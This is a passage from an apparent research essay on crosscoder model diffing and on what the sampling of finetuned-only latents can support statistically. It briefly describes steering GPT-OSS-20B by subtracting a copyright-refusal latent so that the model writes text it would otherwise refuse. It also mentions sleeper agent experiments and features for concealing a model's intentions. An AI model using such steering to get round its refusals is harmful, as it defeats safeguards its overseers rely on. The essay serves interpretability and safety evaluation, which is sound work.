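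These studies used SAEs on single models. For latents that differ between two models, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* provides the most direct evidence. It reports three runs with the same settings but different seeds. The broad latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all three runs. The narrower latents, such as the one for Taiwan's sovereignty, each appeared in two, as did a latent for American exceptionalism in Llama.

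Three runs are too few to say how reliably a latent recurs. By the Wilson interval, a latent that appears in all three could have a true recurrence rate as low as 44 percent, and one that appears in two could have a rate anywhere from 21 to 94 percent. The broad latent is much better supported than the narrower ones because it also appeared in two further runs with smaller reserved groups, and a similar latent appeared in a comparison of a different pair of models.

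A latent that recurs across training seeds can still reflect a systematic error. The false finetuned-only latents in L1 crosscoders come from the loss, so retraining with another seed would produce more of them.

### What each study's sample supports

The main studies chose latents in different ways, so their results support different claims:

| Study | Finetuned-only or exclusive latents available | Latents chosen | What the sample supports |
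|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3 Sonnet | 4,000 to 5,000 | a few cherrypicked ones | some are clear |
| Gemma 2 2B replication | about 225 | the most interesting of a handful | some are clear |
| Minder and colleagues, by hand | 134 | 15, including eight of the top eleven | at least 11% are clear, and most of the top eleven |
| Minder and colleagues, automated | 3,176 under L1, 134 under BatchTopK | 3,176 from each crosscoder | how scores vary within and between the lists |
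| *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* | about 6,550 per model | 500 per group, then filtered | how exclusive the readable, steerable ones are |

The automated scores in Minder and colleagues' study are the strongest of these for comparing groups, because they cover the whole L1 list. Choosing latents therefore adds no sampling error, although choosing texts and excerpts still adds some. The scores are good evidence that, in the L1 crosscoder, the latents most affected by shrinkage and decoupling are harder to describe. They are weaker evidence about the 134 BatchTopK latents that the paper calls highly interpretable, because these make up only 4 percent of that crosscoder's matched list.

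*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* sampled randomly from the latents its new crosscoder reserves for each model, which is unusual and valuable. Removing the unreadable ones afterward made sense for its purpose, since an exclusivity score based on steering means little if steering has no clear effect. But the remaining latents can't be used to estimate how many exclusive latents are readable.

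The standard crosscoder's 500 latents per model also complicate the comparison, because they were the most one-sided ones rather than a random sample. The longer decoder vector was typically about eight times the length of the shorter one for the Llama latents and five times for the Qwen latents. The top 50 would have been more one-sided, so the new design's advantage in exclusivity scores depends partly on the choice of 500.

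The best-known examples, such as the political latents, came from a search in which a language model read each latent's description and flagged those related to topics such as censorship, prejudice, deception or violence. The researchers then examined the flagged latents and tested the promising ones. They say most exclusive latents did not represent meaningful differences in behaviour. If most of the flagged latents concern sensitive topics, that is only because the instructions asked for them. The shares of latents flagged in the sleeper agent experiments had a similar weakness, which became apparent only when the researchers ran a control.

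### When one latent is enough

These objections apply to claims about what share of features are of a certain kind. A single well-tested example is enough to show that such features exist.

For example, researchers comparing OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model found a latent that controls refusals based on copyright among those reserved for GPT-OSS-20B. They had not known about this difference beforehand. Subtracting the latent's direction made the model attempt text it would otherwise refuse to write, and adding it made the model refuse a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. When the refusals stopped, the model usually invented text instead of reciting the protected work, so the latent seems to control the refusal without giving access to memorized text.

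The result shows that GPT-OSS-20B has a direction with this effect, even though the researchers found the latent by searching and it is one of more than 13,000 reserved for the two models. For a safety reviewer, that may be more useful than an accurate estimate of the share of latents that are readable, because one feature for concealing the model's intentions would be a concern even if the other 4,499 were harmless.

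But a search through thousands of latents will also find some that pass a test by luck. If a test wrongly passes 1 percent of latents, and a researcher applies it to 4,500 that have no real meaning, about 45 will pass, as many as were genuinely clear in the example at the start. The researcher therefore needs to retest a promising latent on material not used to find it. Minder and colleagues do this for descriptions with minimal pairs. For the political latents, the researchers steered both models on 30 prompts and found a strong effect only in the expected model. When they tried prompts about other countries, the models still mentioned China or the United States, so the latents do not represent political propaganda in general.

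A claim that a feature exists also has to stay within what the tests cover. The copyright latent shows that one model has a direction for this kind of refusal, but not that the other model lacks the concept or that another training run would find the same latent.

### What a sound estimate would need

No published study of finetuned-only latents gives an estimate of the readable share that deals with all four samples. A study that did would need the following:

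- **Random draws.** The researchers decide on the group and the sample size in advance, choose latents at random from the full list, and report every one, including those that are rarely active. About 200 latents would give an interval of roughly 13 percentage points.
- **A control group of shared latents.** If 30 percent of finetuned-only latents are readable, the figure means little until we know whether it is 35 or 80 percent for shared ones. The control latents should be about as dense as the others and come with the same number of excerpts. With 200 in each group, a difference between 30 and 40 percent would be only just detectable.
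- **Blind rating.** The raters don't know which group a latent belongs to. Some of the sets they read should combine excerpts from unrelated latents, to measure how often people see a theme where there is none. If raters call 10 percent of these mixed sets readable and 30 percent of the real ones, the corrected share is (30 − 10)/(100 − 10), or 22 percent, assuming that they recognize every latent that is truly readable.
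- **Several seeds.** The researchers train several dictionaries with the same settings and draw latents from each.

The last requirement can change the result considerably. Suppose a researcher trains five crosscoders and reads 40 latents from each. The numbers of readable latents are 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, which is 60 out of 200. Treating them as one sample gives the earlier interval of 24 to 37 percent. But the share ranges from 10 to 50 percent between dictionaries, far more than chance in choosing the latents would explain. The researcher really has five measurements, with an average of 30 percent and a standard deviation of 15.8 points. The interval for the average is then

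30 ± 2.78 × 15.8/√5 = 30 ± 19.6

or about 10 to 50 percent, where 2.78 is the multiplier for a 95 percent interval based on five measurements. Reading another thousand latents from the same five crosscoders would hardly narrow it.

Training several crosscoders with different seeds is practical for small models. Minder and colleagues estimate that training one on Gemma 2 2B takes about ten hours on a single A100, a common data-centre chip, so five would take about 50 hours. The same recorded activations can be used for every seed. For a model the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and a dictionary of a million latents, training several seeds would take far more compute, but drawing 200 latents at random from the existing dictionary would require no new training.
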